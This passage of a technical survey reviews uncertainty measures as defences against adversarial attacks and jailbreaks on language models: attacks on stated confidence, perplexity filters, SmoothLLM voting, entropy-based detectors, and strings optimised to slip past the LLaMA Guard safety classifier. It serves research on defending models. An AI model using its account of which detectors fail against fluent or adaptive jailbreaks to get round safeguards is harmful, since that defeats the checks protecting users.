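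The condition's usefulness also depends on how distance is measured. Tramèr and colleagues' two changes to the goldfinch photograph, the pineapple and the imperceptible noise, both have a length of 19. With L₁ = 0.35 and L₂ = 2.6, both must move the features by between 6.6 and 49, so the constraint doesn't guarantee that the pineapple moves them further. Liu and colleagues state the condition for a distance that reflects meaning, and argue that the two limits together encourage a network to learn one. But Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

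In practice, the limits did not protect SNGP from Zeng and colleagues' attack, which made it accept nearly all of the unfamiliar house numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg also repeat a warning that uncertainty estimates from single networks of this kind depend heavily on the architecture and training.

A related method, DDU, uses two separate scores. As *probly* (2026) describes it, DDU fits a Gaussian to each class's features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty, and it uses the entropy of the softmax to measure aleatoric uncertainty. An image near a decision boundary can have high entropy even if its features are familiar, and a single score based on distance would miss that uncertainty.

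### Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment

Hiremath and Hiremath try to combine sensitivity and uncertainty in one score. Let S(x) be the average difference between a model's output probabilities at x and at randomly altered versions of x, such as paraphrases. Their score is

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x),

where H is the predictive entropy. A high score means that the output changes a lot although the model expresses little doubt, and the model should then abstain. The score can't detect a model that ignores a change in meaning, because S and H are both low in that case.

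Their main theorem is supposed to show that a low score limits the model's risk under the worst permitted change:

worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + L · SUA(x) + κ(x).

Here L relates differences in output to differences in risk, and κ(x) allows for a model that ignores some interpretations of an ambiguous input. The proof starts from a bound that contains the largest possible change in the output. It then replaces this maximum with the average S, which is usually smaller, and replaces a subtracted entropy term with one that is at least as large. Both steps lower the right-hand side, so the final bound doesn't follow.

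A fair coin gives a counterexample to the theorem. A model that always assigns 50% to each side has a risk of 0.5, whatever the input. Its output never changes, so S is zero, and its entropy is 0.693. Since the model is correct, κ is zero. With λ = L = 1, the theorem would cap the worst-case risk at 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, but a risk can't be negative.

The experiments cover question answering, inference between sentences and topic classification. On question answering, the method predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.621 for an ordinary model, but it also changes how the model is trained, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Hiremath and Hiremath do not name the datasets, so the results can't be reproduced from their description.

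## Does the relation hold in language models?

The link between input sensitivity and uncertainty is harder to define for a language model, because its input doesn't vary continuously. The model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can only keep or replace a token. A small change to a text therefore means editing a few characters or tokens, or rewording the text while keeping its meaning.

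These two definitions can conflict. Inserting "not" adds one token and reverses a question, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and leave the question the same. Two changes that each move the input a distance of at most ε/2 move it at most ε together, but two rewordings that each pass a similarity test can together produce a different question. Tramèr's proof that a robust detector yields a robust classifier relies on this bound on the combined distance, so it applies when a small change is defined by the number of edits but not, in general, when it is defined by a test of similar meaning.

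The attacker's goal can also be different. Yin and colleagues' detector was for text classifiers, where a successful attack still produces a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse, and that answer can be harmful because it is correct.

### Measures of uncertainty for text

The most direct measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. It is available at every position in the prompt, before the model has written anything. Perplexity uses the same probabilities but measures how well they predicted the n tokens x₁, …, xₙ that the text actually contains:

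perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)).

Entropy and −log p can differ widely at a single position. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and 100 others 0.0001 each. The entropy is only 0.10 nats, but if the text continues with one of the unlikely tokens, −log p is 9.2 nats.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers. The model answers the same question several times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes. If ten answers are all worded differently, but seven mean one thing and three mean another, the semantic entropy is 0.61. Treating each wording as its own group would give 2.30.

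Verbal confidence is a number the model outputs when prompted to rate its certainty. It is available even when a company hides its model's probabilities. None of these measures is a predictive variance, because they all come from one set of weights. Sampled answers differ because the model picks tokens at random, not because several plausible models give different answers.

### Stated confidence under attack

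Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used 200 questions from each of three datasets: one on medicine, one on common misconceptions, and one of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Each model gave an answer and a confidence percentage, whether directly, after reasoning, with a confidence for each step, or as an average over several samples. The attacker saw only this text and searched for edits to the question that lowered the percentage while keeping the question's similarity to the original above a threshold.

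| Models | Edits | Average drop in confidence | Questions with a drop | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 points | 29% | 22% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 7.6 points | 43% | 42% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 4.7 points | 33% | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 4.8 points | 38% | 13% | 33% |

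When an attack on the first two models worked, it lowered the stated confidence by about 18 points, for example from 90% to 72%.

The rates of changed answers may be misleading. In one setting, the attack changed 100% of Llama-3-8B's right answers, but the published percentages imply that the model had got only 7 of the 200 questions right before the attack. It got 126 right when it answered without reasoning first, so the program that extracted the answers may have been failing. Deleting words can also change what a question means.

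In a more informative control experiment, Obadinma and Zhu added 20 random confidence-related words to the model's instructions. When Llama-3-8B answered directly, these words changed between 14% and 28% of its right answers, depending on the question set. Its average stated confidence fell by less than one point on two of the sets and rose by six points on the third. The answers were sensitive to the input, but the stated confidence did not reflect this. Hiremath and Hiremath's alignment score is meant to detect this kind of failure.

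In other tests, too, stated confidence responded too little to changes in the input. As Obadinma and Zhu removed more words from a question, starting with the most important, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even when most of the question was gone. In sentiment classification, attacks that did not target confidence lowered it by at most five points, although they were effective at reducing accuracy.

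Yet the stated confidence for any single question is not stable. Paraphrasing unattacked prompts changed Llama-3-8B's stated confidence in 34% to 92% of cases, depending on the questions and the answer format. Paraphrasing, one of the defences in the study, did little to undo the attacks, and random character edits and a perplexity filter also mostly failed.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The simplest way to estimate such a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and take the share of answers that match the most common one. Compared with this method, asking the model to state its confidence gave a calibration error 8.6% higher on average, while paraphrasing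 the question between samples gave an error only 3.1% lower.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and leaves the model with less varied ones. In their idealised account, training turns the original probability π₀ of a line of reasoning t into

π(t | x) ∝ π₀(t | x) · exp(R(x, t)/β),

where R is the reward and β sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original. Suppose the original model gives two lines of reasoning, which lead to different answers, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first earns a reward 1 higher. With β = 1 its probability becomes 0.80, and with β = 0.25 it becomes 0.99. The samples then agree almost every time, even if the answer is no more likely to be right.

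To restore some variety and improve the uncertainty estimates, Biéchy and colleagues reworded harmless questions in ways borrowed from jailbreaks. The two most effective kinds of rewording raised the entropy of the answers by 65% and 48%, and lowered the calibration error by 16% and 14%, without a significant loss of accuracy.

As with temperature scaling, lower confidence alone could explain much of the better calibration. The Brier score, which also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved by less than 5%. On school mathematics problems, where the models were about 95% accurate, the rewording did not significantly worsen calibration, so it doesn't seem to lower confidence by the same amount everywhere.

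Wording can also affect whether a model answers at all. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures how often models refuse one version of a safe request but accept a paraphrase of it. Overall refusal rates don't show this inconsistency.

### Perplexity filters and votes over random edits

Early automatic jailbreaks used a gradient-guided search to find a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The strings mostly looked like gibberish. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000, which corresponds to a typical token probability below one in a thousand (cited in Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, *Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026). A simple perplexity threshold could therefore catch most of these attacks.

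SmoothLLM, also from 2023, relies on small changes breaking the adversarial strings. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Changing 10% of the characters cut the attack's success rate below 1%.

The method resembles randomised smoothing, but its guarantee is weaker because it assumes that changing a certain number of characters breaks the attack. Cohen and colleagues' certificate needs no such assumption. If the edits have a 0.8 probability of breaking the attack in each copy, they break it in at least half of ten copies 99.4% of the time. If the probability is 0.2, they do so only 3.3% of the time, so voting over ten copies is a worse defence than using a single edited copy.

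Newer attacks use fluent text, which is neither improbable nor fragile. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks (2026)* compares ways to make a model's answer less faithful by changing the question's wording but not its meaning. Searches over individual tokens had low success rates and often produced text with very high perplexity. Rewordings written by language models worked better and had much lower perplexity.

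Pratap and colleagues tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, none adapted to any defence, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. On average, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence, 15.2% under SmoothLLM and 16.0% under a similar vote over paraphrases. The perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of its five thresholds. Changing a few characters doesn't alter the meaning of a fluent request, and a good paraphrase preserves the harmful part.

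Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the averages mostly reflect the other two. On Phi-4, one of these two, SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random edits disrupted the model's refusals more than they disrupted the attack. Chance may explain part of the increase, since the perplexity filter can only block prompts, yet the attack success rate on Gemma 4 rose from 0 to 5% when it was used.

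### Entropy along the prompt

An average over the whole prompt can hide a change partway through. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point where an appended string begins. They compare each token's entropy with the typical entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the user's text. If Zₜ is the difference, divided by the typical spread, the detector keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

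Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

It raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. Forty tokens with an average Z of 0.5 raise the sum by about 20, even if no single token has an unusually high Z.

The test used 1,012 harmful requests with strings from five attack methods, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities, so overall perplexity was useless for telling the two groups apart. Each score in the second column is based on the highest average −log p in any short stretch of the prompt, using the best stretch length for each model.

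| Model | AUROC of overall perplexity | AUROC of highest local perplexity | AUROC of accumulated entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement came from summing over tokens rather than from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running sum of −log p did even better, with an AUROC of 0.92, while the highest entropy of any single token scored only 0.71. Prompt length may also contribute, because the highest value of a running sum tends to grow with length even when nothing changes.

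Some of the attack methods in the test were designed to keep perplexity low, and some strings were designed to get past a separate safety classifier. None were designed to keep the accumulated entropy low, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might try to do this.

A running sum also needs some evidence at each step. Pratap and colleagues applied the same kind of sum to conversations that split a harmful request over four turns, using a harmfulness score for each turn instead of entropy. It flagged 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the conversations without one. Each turn looked harmless, so it added little to the total.

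Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy inside the network. They applied the model's final output step to the results of earlier layers to get a provisional next-token distribution at each one. They then compared a prompt's average entropy with its trend.

Kendall's τ measures trend as the share of token pairs in which the later token has higher entropy, minus the share in which it has lower entropy. If the entropies along a prompt are 3.0, 2.5, 2.7 and 1.0, the later value is lower in five of the six pairs, so τ is −0.67. Reversing the order changes τ to +0.67 but leaves the average at 2.3. Another measure counts how often entropy moves in a given direction from one token to the next. Downward moves indicate a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen, but upward moves do in Gemma, so the direction has to be learned from labelled examples.

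The table gives the AUROC for telling harmful requests from ordinary chat prompts, about two thirds of the way through each network.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Share of steps in the harmful direction | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The average was a weak signal on Llama and Gemma but a good one on Qwen. The trend was more consistent across the models. It was also more informative in the middle layers than in the last one, especially on Gemma, where the AUROC of τ, averaged over six pairs of datasets, fell from 0.80 to 0.46.

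The average AUROC of the step measure fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma when the comparison was with harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. A detector using it would flag these harmless prompts more readily than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. They didn't check whether the harmful requests got harmful answers, compare their measures with perplexity or prompt length, or test an attacker who knows about the detector.

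Entropy may be more useful when combined with other signals. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined it with uncertainty scores and geometric features in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, and found the combination more effective than any one of them alone. It cut the success rate of attacks by up to 51% compared with earlier defences in tests with jailbreaks and with instructions hidden in other text.

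### Confident harmful answers

Semantic entropy helps detect invented facts, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet (2026)* describes an automated research project that tried to use semantic entropy to detect jailbreaks. The method did not work well, and the project then investigated whether this was because the model's answers were consistent.

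*Furina (2026)* reports a pattern that would explain such a failure. As harmful requests were reworded more heavily, disagreement among the sampled answers usually rose and then fell, because the models went from consistently refusing, to sometimes complying, to consistently complying. An attacker who keeps searching until the model always complies will therefore get low disagreement, as happens with images pushed well past a decision boundary.

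Jailbreaks also differ from image misclassifications in that the model's output can be correct. A better image classifier should give a wrong label a lower probability, but a language model that complies with a harmful request may give accurate instructions that it learned from many sources. Its next-token entropy can then be low, its sampled answers can agree, and its stated confidence can be high and well calibrated. More training data on the subject would make it more certain. These uncertainty scores estimate whether an answer is correct, but a jailbreak detector has to determine whether the model should have given it.

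A safety classifier predicts whether a request is allowed, so uncertainty about that label would be relevant. But attackers can target it like any other classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues included strings optimised to make the safety classifier LLaMA Guard judge harmful requests as safe, and they note that these strings lowered the share of attacks it caught.
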